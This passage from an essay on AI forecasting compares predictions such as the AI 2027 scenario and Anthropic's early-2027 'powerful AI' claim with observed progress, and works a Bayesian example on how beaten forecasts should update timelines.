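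*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

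A writer in an exchange on Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers, while AI's measured boost to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Better measurement may explain part of the change, but the change also suggests that a gap between test scores and usefulness can close quickly, at least in AI companies.

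Another forecast that can be checked soon is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", in Dario Amodei's sense, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely. By Todd's rule for company leaders, a short delay would be normal, and the prediction would look seriously wrong only if it were several years late.

### Why beaten forecasts don't show that the threshold is near

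If forecasters keep underestimating AI, they may also be underestimating how soon it will match top humans at everything. Their errors are stronger evidence of this the more surprising AI's results would be if that threshold were still far away.

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold by 2030, and then benchmark scores rise very fast. If they think such a rise would be 90% likely in a world where AI reaches the threshold by 2030 and 80% likely in one where it doesn't, their estimate should rise only to 22%. If the second figure were 30% instead of 80%, their estimate should rise to 43%.

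Both camps in the joint essay expected AI to saturate most benchmarks within a few years, so they are close to the first case. The researchers who did not expect a result like the Navier–Stokes proof until 2054 are closer to the second. They were badly wrong about AI, so they have more reason to reconsider their other dates.

But the largest surprises have come on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's task set. The author had expected about four times. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, so forecasters could underestimate AI's progress on every benchmark and still be right about its progress on the judgment that an analyst needs for an unfamiliar market.

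Progress on ordinary work has been less dramatic. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Even if it reaches 95% by 2030, AI's work would still fall below a minimal standard on one task in twenty, and top professionals do much better than the minimum. Todd, most other forecasters and both camps were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.
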